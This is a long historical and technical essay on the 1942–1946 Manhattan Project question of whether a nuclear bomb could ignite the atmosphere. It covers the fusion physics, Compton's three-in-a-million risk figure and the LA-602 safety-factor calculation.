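# The Manhattan Project's atmospheric ignition question as a precedent for racing under catastrophic uncertainty

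## The wartime race for the bomb and the physics behind the fear

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. It ran from 1942 to 1946, cost nearly two billion dollars and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. In the summer of 1942, when the project had no weapons laboratory and no more than specks of bomb material, a small group of theoretical physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air that would spread around the globe and kill everyone. They calculated that it could not. Nobody outside the secret project had checked their reasoning when it exploded a test device in the New Mexico desert three years later.

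The danger they considered is now called atmospheric ignition. Some see the episode as a reckless gamble, others as a question that competent people raised and settled. It also serves as a precedent. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) searched the bomb's history for hints that might help the builders of later technologies, including artificial intelligence, but warned against expecting events to play out the same way again.

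### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had been bombarding uranium with neutrons, found barium among the products. Uranium is element 92 and barium is element 56, so something drastic had happened. Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague and by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch took a word from biology and called the process fission. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, puts the energy at roughly 200 MeV per split nucleus, against a few electron-volts for each molecule of burning paper. (An MeV is a million electron-volts.)

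Fission also releases neutrons. Uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, releases an average of about 2.5 per fission, and each can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that in pure uranium-235 a neutron travels for 2.6 billionths of a second before it splits a nucleus and releases two more. At that rate, a single fission grows in some eighty doublings, or about 200 billionths of a second, into enough fissions to use up a kilogram of the metal.

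A fission chain reaction needs a lump of fuel above a critical size, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface. The reaction also stops itself, because it heats the metal until it flies apart and lets the neutrons out. And it needs nuclei that split and release more neutrons when a neutron hits them, which the nitrogen and oxygen in air do not. The reaction therefore cannot spread from the uranium through the atmosphere, and the fear of 1942 was about fusion instead.

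### Fusion, and why it needs heat

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones, which can also release energy. The idea began in astronomy. Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920 that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and a Cambridge team produced fusion in the laboratory in 1934 (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023, *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*). In *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, Chadwick and Reed (2024) trace the word "fusion" to 1950. The wartime physicists wrote "thermonuclear" instead, meaning driven by heat.

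A neutron has no charge, so it can enter a nucleus at any speed. Two nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other more strongly as they approach, until they are close enough for the short-range nuclear force to pull them together. The energy they need to overcome this repulsion is called the Coulomb barrier. It grows with the product of their charges, which is 1 for two hydrogen nuclei and 49 (7 × 7) for two nitrogen nuclei.

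Heat gives nuclei the speed they need to overcome their electrical repulsion. Temperature measures the average energy of particles' random motion, so physicists often quote it in energy units, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion kelvin. The centre of the Sun, at some 15 million kelvin, is at only 0.0013 MeV. The repulsion barrier between deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, is about 0.3 MeV, and the barrier for ordinary hydrogen is no lower, so by this comparison the Sun should be too cool for fusion.

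It does, for two reasons. In any hot gas a few particles move much faster than the average. And quantum mechanics lets a nucleus pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. George Gamow worked out the odds in the 1920s. In the simplest form, which treats the nuclei as points, the probability is

P ≈ exp(−2πZ₁Z₂e²/ħv)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons, e is the unit of charge, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and v is the speed at which the nuclei approach. The charges sit in the exponent. At equal speeds the exponent for two nitrogen nuclei is 49 times as large as for two hydrogen nuclei, and at equal temperatures the comparison is worse still for nitrogen, which is heavier and so moves more slowly. Most of the case against atmospheric ignition starts here.

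Physicists express the overall likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, an imaginary target area around the nucleus, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Tunnelling sets the general trend of a cross section, but theory alone could not always supply the value. In 1942, for example, physicists had no theoretical reason to expect deuterium to react much more readily with tritium than with itself. When a team at Purdue University measured the reaction in 1943, Hans Bethe, the leading expert on fusion in stars, at first did not believe the result. Further measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 found a cross section a hundred times that of deuterium with itself, because the combined nucleus happens to have an energy level that favours the reaction. No one had measured the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, so the physicists who studied whether the air could ignite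 deliberately assumed a high value for its cross section to allow for error.

### Why a bomb raised the question of the air

Nobody had ever made anything on Earth as hot as a fission bomb would be. *Chapter II: Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, from the American handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, puts the material of a fission weapon at several tens of millions of degrees, compared with at most 5,000°C for a conventional explosive. Before anyone had built a bomb, estimates varied a good deal. In the technical half of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls predicted temperatures of the order of 10¹⁰ degrees, or close to 1 MeV, if most of the uranium reacted. In the half for laymen, they compared the heat to the interior of the Sun, which is several hundred times cooler than their technical estimate and closer to the temperature bombs actually reached.

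In 1941 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion in deuterium. The idea led to the hydrogen bomb, which Teller's circle called the "Super", but it also raised the question of whether a bomb could ignite the air or sea around it. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that its nuclei break up and rearrange more easily than those of oxygen. They add that the physicists also considered nitrogen reacting with hydrogen from water vapour. The sea was a concern because it holds an enormous quantity of hydrogen, which has a much lower barrier to fusion.

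A few fusion reactions near the fireball would not add to the bomb's casualties. To spread, the reaction would have to release more energy in each newly heated parcel of air than that parcel lost, so that the next parcel also became hot enough to react. Very hot air loses energy mainly through bremsstrahlung, the radiation electrons emit when nuclei deflect them, which escapes because cool air is transparent to it. The physicists therefore had to compare the energy released by fusion with the energy lost, rather than calculate how neutrons multiplied from one generation to the next.

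Popular accounts confuse fission chain reactions with atmospheric ignition. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes "a chain reaction that would light the atmosphere on fire", which mixes the language of fission with that of chemical burning. The physicists are partly responsible, since they also wrote of a "self-propagating chain" of reactions in air. A fission chain needs only a stray neutron to start, not heat, and stops when its fuel flies apart, whereas atmospheric ignition would have to start from extreme heat and keep producing more. Ignition would also change atomic nuclei, unlike chemical burning, in which atoms combine with oxygen and their nuclei stay the same.

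### The race

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933 and kept quiet about it because he saw its military use. According to Ord, three other physicists or groups thought of the same possibility within about a week after news of fission broke in January 1939. Szilard begged for silence, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and on 29 April 1939 a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany.

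Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about "extremely powerful bombs" and German interest in the research. Roosevelt approved uranium research that October because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history (Gosling, 2010). The first grant was $6,000.

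The fullest early argument for racing came in March 1940 from Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working together in Birmingham. They argued that the bomb would be practically irresistible and that no shelter would protect people from it on a large scale. They had no information that Germany was building one, but the theoretical data were all in print, so it might be, and the separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. The most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so a country that waited for proof would start too late. They concluded that Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. They doubted that Britain could decently use one, because the radioactivity would kill so many civilians.

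This argument rests on the danger of being second. It requires only that a rival be possible, and absence of evidence does not weaken it, because a hidden programme and no programme look the same from outside. Frisch said later that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German had very probably had it too. Ord judges the decision to race reasonable given what people knew, though with a fairly predictable downside, since signs of American work spurred the German effort a little. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. Allied fears lasted until intelligence teams reached the Continent in 1944.

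Frisch and Peierls's argument for a counter-threat addresses a weapon that an enemy might use, but not a shared hazard, meaning a danger that would strike every side whichever side set it off. They had no reason to consider one in 1940. Two years later, as Ord points out, a German test could have ignited the air just as an American one could, so American restraint alone would not have removed the danger. Warning the Germans might have helped, but it would also have told them that a bomb was feasible, and Frisch and Peierls had urged strict secrecy for fear that a rumour would set a German scientist thinking.

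Their memorandum also shows how far good physicists could miss on a quantity no one had measured. They estimated the critical size at about a pound, though to their credit they named it as their one real uncertainty. A year later the British government's MAUD Committee, which had taken up their idea, estimated that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms, and the uranium bomb of 1945 contained about 64. The low estimate made a bomb look easier to build, for Germany as well as for Britain, which made the case for hurrying seem stronger than it was.

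The MAUD report reached Washington in 1941 but went unread by most of the people who needed it until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why. Roosevelt approved a faster programme that October, two months before Pearl Harbor, and full-scale construction in June 1942. According to Ord, spending rose from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, opened in the spring of 1943. Fusion was on its programme from the start. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reproduces the agenda of the laboratory's first conference, which includes a session by Teller on thermonuclear reactions.

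### The people

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, joined the bomb work in October 1941, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). He convened the 1942 meeting where the fear arose and later directed Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a Hungarian who had left Germany in 1933, asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and spent the next decade pursuing the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, also a refugee from Germany, had explained how stars produce energy. He did the first calculation against ignition and later headed the theory division at Los Alamos. Arthur Compton, an authority on how radiation scatters off electrons, was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. He ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which developed reactors for making plutonium, the other bomb material.

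Emil Konopinski, the youngest of the group, was the first-named author of the main written calculation. Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student, but Chadwick and colleagues show that George Uhlenbeck advised his thesis at Michigan and that he then held a fellowship under Bethe. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer with no training in nuclear physics, commanded the project from September 1942.

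### Timeline, 1942 to 1946

- July 1942: Oppenheimer's group meets at Berkeley, and Teller raises the possibility of ignition.
- 13 August 1942: the Army creates the Manhattan District.
- 2 December 1942: Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining fission chain reaction.
- April 1943: Los Alamos holds its first conference.
- 16 July 1945: the project explodes the first atomic bomb, in the test called Trinity.
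- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- August 1946: Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller complete "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", the Los Alamos report LA-602.

### The kinds of source

The evidence for what these people thought is uneven. LA-602 sets out the physics in full, but it dates from a year after the test, so it cannot by itself show what the physicists had worked out beforehand. Oppenheimer's own summary of the Berkeley meeting, from August 1942, remains classified. Some letters are available. In one from July 1942, printed by Chadwick and Reed, Oppenheimer asks for fusion measurements and wants the subject kept "secret squared". In another, from that September, Compton reports to Washington on the new ideas. Such letters are better evidence of dates and moods than of arguments. The vivid details come mostly from memories recorded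 ten to fifty years later. Compton gave his best-known account in 1959. Bethe gave his to the journalist John Horgan in 1991 and guessed that Compton had spoken in 1947 or 1948, as Horgan notes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Later memories are not always less reliable. Teller wrote in 1955 that Konopinski's proposal to use tritium had been a "mere guess", but Konopinski said in 1986 that he had known of pre-war work. Chadwick thought Konopinski was mistaken until his colleague Mark Paris found a forgotten 1938 paper that supported Konopinski's account.

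## Summer 1942: how the fear was raised and what Compton decided

Physicists met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to check the theory of a fission bomb. Fermi's experiments in Chicago had made it very likely that a reactor would soon produce plutonium, and Compton's Chicago project had put Oppenheimer in charge of weapon theory. Oppenheimer called in a handful of theorists for a summer study of "two months or so", as Bethe recalled in a 1996 recording, *Invitation from Oppenheimer to join the Manhattan Project* (Web of Stories). In *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), Robert Serber, Oppenheimer's chief assistant, lists Bethe, Teller, Konopinski, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch and Richard Tolman among the participants.

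The group ran out of work on fission almost at once, because Serber and his students had already worked out most of the theory. The visitors mostly listened, and then, as Serber tells it, everyone wanted to talk about something interesting. For Teller that was the Super. He came in each morning with a new scheme, and overnight Bethe would prove it wrong. For instance, Teller had calculated how hot the burning deuterium would get without allowing for the radiation that would carry the heat away. Bethe included that loss, and in Serber's view Teller never managed to fix his calculations.

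In the same discussions, Teller asked whether an atomic bomb hot enough to ignite the deuterium of the Super might also ignite the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a great deal of energy. The idea was less far-fetched in 1942 than it sounds now because, as Bethe told Horgan, the group then thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite. They learned only later how difficult it is.

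Bethe treated the question like Teller's other proposals and calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and react. He found it "incredibly unlikely".

### How long the question stayed open

Accounts differ on how long anyone worried. Serber called it "a question only for a few hours". In an old story retold by John Lestone, a present-day scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away and came back an hour later to say "rubbish". Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed the danger was real "from the first minute", according to science writer Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

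Yet Bethe also told Horgan that Oppenheimer "got quite excited", called it a "terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton. In this account, Teller quickly accepted Bethe's numbers, but Oppenheimer accepted them only when he returned. A train journey from California to the Midwest and back took several days in 1942, so Oppenheimer may well have still considered the question open most of a week after it was settled in Berkeley, possibly by the evening of the day it was raised.

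Teller dated the settling of the question even later. In his 1955 history of the hydrogen bomb, which Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes at length, he credited Konopinski with proving that the Super "could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean". Time places this after Los Alamos opened in 1943. Both men can be right about the dates, because Teller was writing about a much bigger bomb than the one Bethe had first considered. Bethe satisfied himself in 1942 that a fission bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Konopinski later did the fuller work that covered the Super. Bethe called Konopinski's calculations "much better" than his own.

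They still remembered the episode differently. Bethe and Serber remembered a wild idea that a competent man refuted, although Serber allowed that somebody had to answer it, while Teller remembered a problem that needed a proof. Bethe and Teller each had some reason to remember it his way. By 1991 Bethe was tired of a story he considered "absolute nonsense" and hoped to "kill it once more". Teller was sharing out the credit for the hydrogen bomb, and Konopinski deserved more of it if the problem had been real.

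### The journey to Otsego Lake

Compton gave his account in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. As Ball summarises it, Compton was on a short holiday with his wife and son at a lakeside house in Michigan when Oppenheimer telephoned to say he was coming to see him. Oppenheimer took the train, and Compton drove him to the lake, where they could talk in secret and Oppenheimer explained the danger. Ball dates the trip to July 1943 and has it start from Los Alamos, but it took place a year earlier and started in a different state. The Historical Marker Database's *Otsego Lake State Park* reproduces a park sign that dates the meeting to 1942 and places it at what is now the beach.

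Two other versions exist. Serber wrote that Oppenheimer "made the big mistake of mentioning it on the telephone", that Compton lacked the sense to keep quiet, and that the idea then got into a document that went to Washington, and the question kept coming back from there. Wiescher writes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that Oppenheimer took a train to Chicago to consult Compton as the leading expert on how radiation would cool the fireball. For the trip, Wiescher cites an article in *Michigan History Magazine*, which seems an unlikely source for a visit to Chicago.

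The lake is the best supported of these. Compton was there, and Bethe, who played down everything else about the episode, accepted that the trip took place. He remarked in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's position he would not have bothered to go to Michigan. Serber's telephone call partly fits, since Compton's story also begins with one. But in Serber's version Oppenheimer gave the secret away on the call, while in Compton's he crossed most of the country to speak privately.

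The accounts also differ on what the danger was. Bethe and Serber mention only the air. Compton began with hydrogen, which the bomb might heat enough to fuse, and then the oceans might explode. He turned next to the nitrogen in the air, which he called unstable "though in less degree" in the version that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Ball finds it odd that Compton at first seems to present fusion as the new discovery, when astronomers had been discussing it for two decades. Perhaps Compton was simplifying for lay readers. His story is better evidence of how alarmed Oppenheimer was than of what the theorists had worked out.

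Whether Compton ever learned the answer matters more. Wiescher says that Compton contributed to it, and that wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame later confirmed his estimates of energy loss. Bethe said the opposite. Compton "didn't see my calculations", he told Horgan, still less Konopinski's, and so the fear was "still spooking in his mind" years afterwards. Bethe was guessing about Compton's state of mind, and it is hard to believe that Oppenheimer, having alarmed his superior in person, never told him that the alarm was over. But Compton could have heard the conclusion without checking the argument. In that case he had to take the theorists' word for it when deciding whether to go on, and he might well have kept some doubt.

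### Slavery or a small chance

Compton left two statements about how much risk he would have accepted. The famous one is in his own account of the talk with Oppenheimer, which Ord quotes. He called an explosion of the air or the ocean "the ultimate catastrophe" and said he would rather have seen the Nazis enslave the world than "run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

The other is in Buck's article "The bomb – the end of the world?", which she wrote for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck, who had won the Nobel Prize in literature, repeated the remark about slavery almost word for word. Towards the end, in a passage that Inside Science quotes, she wrote that Compton would not go ahead if calculation proved that the chance of the explosion vaporizing the Earth was more than approximately three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less",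 she added, and the project continued.

Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Score life under the Nazis as 0 and life in a free world as 1. Score the end of mankind as −L, where L says how much worse it is than Nazi rule, measured against the gap between Nazi rule and freedom. Suppose, as Compton's remark does, that holding back means certain slavery, and that building the bomb brings freedom unless it ignites the air, which has probability p. Holding back is then worth 0, and going ahead is worth (1 − p) − pL. Going ahead is the better choice only when

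p < 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still proceed. If Compton would have refused any chance at all, the threshold is zero, which no finite L can produce. A threshold of three in a million gives an L of about 333,000. A decision-maker with that L is very strongly averse to extinction but would still accept a small risk of it. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

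L depends on how likely the bomb was to make the difference between freedom and slavery. If that chance was one in ten, the same threshold would imply an L of about 33,000, because a smaller expected benefit would have justified the same risk.

Compton's remark about slavery makes no exception for small chances, and a reader who had only the memoir would never guess that he allowed one. On a charitable reading, he was still consistent. People who refuse to "run a chance" of something usually mean a chance worth worrying about, and when Buck pressed him, he may have meant three in a million as the point below which he stopped worrying.

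Both statements also assume that an American decision to stop would have kept the world safe, although a German bomb would have carried the same risk of ignition. If Germany had won the war with its own bomb, Compton would have accepted Nazi slavery without sparing the world that risk. His remark conveys how bad extinction would be, but it leaves the possibility of a German bomb out of the choice he faced. This is surprising, because fear of a German bomb was the reason for the project.

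The two men's decision at the lake was more modest than either statement. According to Ball, they saw no option but to keep working on the bomb, because German scientists were probably working on one, and to try to quantify the risk in the meantime. This was easier to defend because the project had no bomb to explode in 1942, and neither calculation nor design work could ignite anything. Compton could let the work continue and still refuse later to let anyone set the bomb off.

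### Where three in a million came from

In Buck's article, a chance of three in a million is the limit above which Compton would have stopped. Nobody at Berkeley or Los Alamos is known to have calculated that figure, but many later writers have presented it as the physicists' estimate of the risk they took. Buck is partly to blame, because her next sentence implies that a calculation produced a probability just under the limit, which would have been a remarkable coincidence.

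In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked for a basis for the figure and found none. He pointed out that LA-602, the main written calculation, contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. Its result is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which is not a probability, and the physicists never converted it into one.

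Buck's readers seem to have taken the number calmly, since Kent knew of no controversy in 1959. In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited it in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley feared that a nuclear explosion could burn all the nitrogen in the air and all the hydrogen in the sea and melt the planet to its core. By then the limit had become a probability, which Dudley, according to Bethe, put at "slightly less than three parts in a million".

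Bethe replied in the same journal in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He agreed with Dudley that there must be no nuclear war, but objected to adding a false reason to the many good ones. Dudley conceded some points and raised new possibilities, in particular that ordinary hydrogen might react in the ocean. The journal's editor closed the correspondence, adding that ordinary hydrogen needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to react, so Bethe's point about the oceans stood.

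Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of chance. If hot air always loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, a thousand explosions are as safe as one. But people also use probabilities to express how sure they are of an argument, and in that sense the probability of ignition is above zero for anyone who thinks Bethe or Konopinski could have made a mistake. Dudley's figure of three in a million was neither a physical chance nor an estimate of how likely the calculation was to be wrong.

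Even people who reject the fear have repeated the misreading. In an addendum to the Bethe interview, Horgan wrote that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of "slightly less" than one in three million. Horgan, too, mistakes the limit for a calculated result, and he changes Buck's figure of three in a million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

### Did Compton say it?

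In April 2000 Kent tried to find out where Compton's figure had come from, and the physicist Kurt Gottfried relayed Bethe's answer. Bethe thought that LA-602 was definitive and that it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible event could create the conditions for ignition. He said Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

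In 1976 Bethe had given a different explanation, that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he said that Compton had invented the number, in which case Buck presumably reported him correctly. Bethe was not party to their conversation, and both explanations start from his certainty that no such probability existed. He is an excellent source on whether anyone at Berkeley calculated three in a million, but a weak one on what Compton told Buck.

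Kent thought Compton probably did say it because, as far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected Buck's article. If she had misreported him, he could easily have said so, and he would have had a strong motive, since the article exposed him to the charge of having gambled with the future of humanity. Kent concluded that Compton presumably believed a real risk of about three in a million was on the borderline of what the Allied bomb effort could justify.

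Compton had time to object. The American Institute of Physics' biographical record *Arthur Holly Compton* dates his death to 15 March 1962, so he lived for two to three years, or slightly more, after the article came out.

The motive is more doubtful. Kent himself says the article caused no controversy, so Compton had little need to defend himself. Buck's portrait of him was also mostly flattering. In it, he would rather be a slave than risk mankind, sets a strict limit, and goes ahead only when the calculated risk meets it. Most of the people who found the number alarming read it in Dudley, thirteen years after Compton's death.

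Compton's silence is evidence that Buck reported him accurately only to the extent that he would have corrected an error. Suppose he would certainly have said nothing if she was accurate, and would have let an error pass four times out of five, which seems fair for a busy scientist and a Sunday supplement. His silence then raises the probability that she was accurate from, say, 50 per cent to about 56. For it to rise from 50 to above 90 per cent, Compton would have to have been likely to correct an error at least nine times out of ten. Kent was careful to say only that he knew of no correction, and Compton could have corrected Buck in a private letter that left no trace in print.

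Ball also wonders how much of the interview really took place, because so many of Buck's quotations repeat *Atomic Quest* nearly verbatim. If she filled out her article from the memoir, the remark about slavery there is not independent evidence that Compton said it twice. Such borrowing may also explain why he did not complain about the article, since most of what he read would have been his own prose.

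Unlike those quotations, the number appears in Buck's article without quotation marks. The word "vaporized" in that sentence is also hers, since earlier in the article she says that the Earth would be vaporized and Compton agrees. So the sentence is her summary of something, and she had no scientific training to help her get it right. But "approximately three in one million" is an oddly specific figure for a novelist to make up. Compton was probably asked how small the chance would have had to be and offered a figure on the spot, which Buck then wrote up as though it had been a rule. This is close to Bethe's second explanation.

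Even if that is right, Kent's further conclusion about Compton's wartime beliefs does not follow. A figure that Compton gave in conversation in the late 1950s is weak evidence of the standard he held in 1942, and his own published account of the meeting with Oppenheimer points to a much stricter one. He also could not have applied the limit at the time, because he needed a probability to compare with it, and Bethe offered only a judgement that summer that the reaction could not happen. Someone would have had to convert that judgement into a probability by estimating the chance that Bethe was wrong, and there is no sign that anyone tried.

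## The calculation that ruled ignition out

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusion would heat a region of already hot air with how fast that region would lose heat. If the region loses heat faster than fusion supplies it at every temperature, the air cools no matter how it was first heated.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew a good deal about how the heated air would cool but very little about how readily nitrogen reacts. Wherever they were unsure, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". Most of their numbers are therefore worst cases, though the most famous one is easy to misread as a prediction.

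### What spreading requires

Fusion releases its energy as the motion of the nuclei it produces, which hit their neighbours and heat them. The reaction spreads only if this heating outpaces the loss through radiation, and LA-602 expresses the comparison as a safety factor:

S(T) = (rate of energy loss at temperature T) / (rate of energy gain at temperature T)

When S is above 1, the reaction dies out. If S fell to 1 at some temperature, that temperature would be an ignition point, like the temperature at which wood catches fire. Konopinski and his colleagues were checking whether air has an ignition point.

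The calculation assumes that the products of a reaction deposit all their energy where the reaction occurs. This makes ignition look more likely than it really was, because some of the products would carry their energy away into cold air.

Even a fireball large enough to trap its own radiation would be too cool to sustain the reaction, because the radiation would take up most of the energy. LA-602 covers this in a sentence about the "heat capacity of space", which a simple calculation can illustrate. The energy held by radiation in equilibrium with matter rises as the fourth power of the temperature, so at very high temperatures the radiation holds nearly all the energy. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air fused and no energy escaped, matter and radiation together would settle at about 0.0014 MeV, or some 16 million kelvin. That is about as hot as the centre of the Sun,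 but far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at any useful rate.

### The choice of reaction

The reactions "most to be feared" were those between pairs of nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and argon are more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways, and the one that mattered most was

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

The products are a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (alpha particle). Complete merging into silicon would release about 27 MeV, but it happens rarely, and the energy leaves as a gamma ray, which doesn't help keep the air hot. The reaction into oxygen and carbon that had worried Teller at Berkeley releases only about 10.5 MeV. The physicists assumed that every nitrogen reaction released the full 17.7 MeV of the magnesium reaction (17.2 MeV using modern masses), ignoring the less energetic outcomes.

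They also looked at hydrogen, which is scarce in ordinary air but would not be in steam over a heated ocean. A proton, the nucleus of ordinary hydrogen, has a charge of only 1, so it gets into a nitrogen nucleus more easily than another nitrogen nucleus does. But they found only two proton reactions with enough energy to matter, and one of them needs nitrogen-15, which makes up about 0.4 per cent of nitrogen. They expected the cross-section for a proton to be about one barn at most, half what they had allowed for reactions between nitrogen nuclei.

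The fast products of one fusion might also react with fresh nitrogen before slowing down. Physicists had measured some of these reactions by firing neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen at energies of a few MeV, and the cross sections peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. The extra reactions could therefore add little to a total that already assumed two barns for the main reaction.

### A cross section nobody had measured

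The two-barn cross section came from geometry. The centres of two touching nitrogen nuclei are about 8 femtometres (8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres) apart, and a circle of that radius has an area of about 2 barns. Using this area as the cross section means assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will react.

The same distance gives the height of the Coulomb barrier. Two unit charges one femtometre apart have an energy of 1.44 MeV, so for two nitrogen nuclei at the point of contact

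B ≈ 1.44 × 49 / 8.3 ≈ 8.5 MeV

The physicists then did the calculation twice. In one version they kept the cross section at 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. In the other they used 2 barns only for collisions above the barrier and multiplied that figure by Gamow's tunnelling probability for collisions below it. By Gamow's formula, nuclei that meet with half the barrier energy get through about once in 80,000 tries, and those with a tenth of it get through about once in 10³⁶.

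To turn a cross section into a rate of heating, they averaged it over the range of speeds in a hot gas. Gamow and Teller had used this method for stars in 1938, as Wiescher and Langanke point out. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach, and the angle brackets mean an average over all collisions. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With the constant cross section this becomes

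gain ≈ 420,000 × √T MeV per second

with T in MeV. At 10 MeV the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. A nucleus at that temperature has an average energy of 15 MeV, so without losses fusion would double it in about 11 millionths of a second.

The nitrogen cross section of 2 barns was an assumption, and Wiescher and Langanke say that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before Trinity because nobody had measured the reaction. The cross section for deuterium and tritium had just turned out to be far from what physicists expected, and even the first measurement of it was inaccurate. Chadwick and colleagues report that the Purdue team found a peak of 2.8 barns at twice the right energy. The modern value for the peak is 5 barns. An error of that size in the nitrogen cross section would exceed the smallest margin in LA-602.

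But the comparison with hydrogen is less worrying than it looks. Deuterium and tritium react best at about 65 thousand electron-volts, where quantum mechanics spreads the approaching nuclei over distances several times their own size. They can react without touching, so their cross section can be much larger than their geometric area. Nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV are heavier and far more energetic, and the corresponding distance is only about a fifteenth of their separation at contact. They therefore behave much more like billiard balls, whose geometric area is close to the maximum possible cross section. The physicists had no measurement of nitrogen's cross section, but they had good reason to expect it to be smaller than the geometric area, and experiments in the 1950s found that it was.

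### Two temperatures in the same air

At these temperatures the air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons, with seven electrons for each nitrogen nucleus. Fusion heats the nuclei, but the electrons radiate the energy away, so how fast the air cools depends on how quickly energy passes from the nuclei to the electrons.

Energy passes slowly from nuclei to electrons because a moving particle gives up its energy most easily to another of about the same mass, and a nitrogen nucleus is some 26,000 times as heavy as an electron. The alpha particles from fusion therefore share their energy with other nuclei first. The nuclei settle at one temperature, Tₙ, and the electrons at a much lower one, Tₑ, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

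Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found Tₑ by setting those two rates equal. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at only about half an MeV. This makes ignition easier, because cooler electrons radiate less. If the electrons were also at 10 MeV, they would lose energy about twenty times as fast.

The energy that electrons lose to bremsstrahlung grows with the square of the nuclear charge, so nitrogen makes them radiate 49 times as strongly as hydrogen does. Nitrogen's high charge makes ignition harder both by raising the barrier to fusion and by making the hot gas cool faster. Physicists had known the theory of bremsstrahlung since the 1930s, so the estimate of energy loss was much more secure than the estimate of energy production.

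### The safety factor

LA-602's assumptions give roughly the following values when combined with standard modern formulas for the radiation and the heating of the electrons. The gain includes tunnelling, and the rates are in MeV per second per nitrogen nucleus.

| Temperature of nuclei | Temperature of electrons | Energy gained | Energy lost | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.16 MeV | 2,300 | 780,000 | about 300 |
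| 3 MeV | 0.27 MeV | 210,000 | 1.2 million | about 6 |
| 10 MeV | 0.47 MeV | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | about 1.7 |

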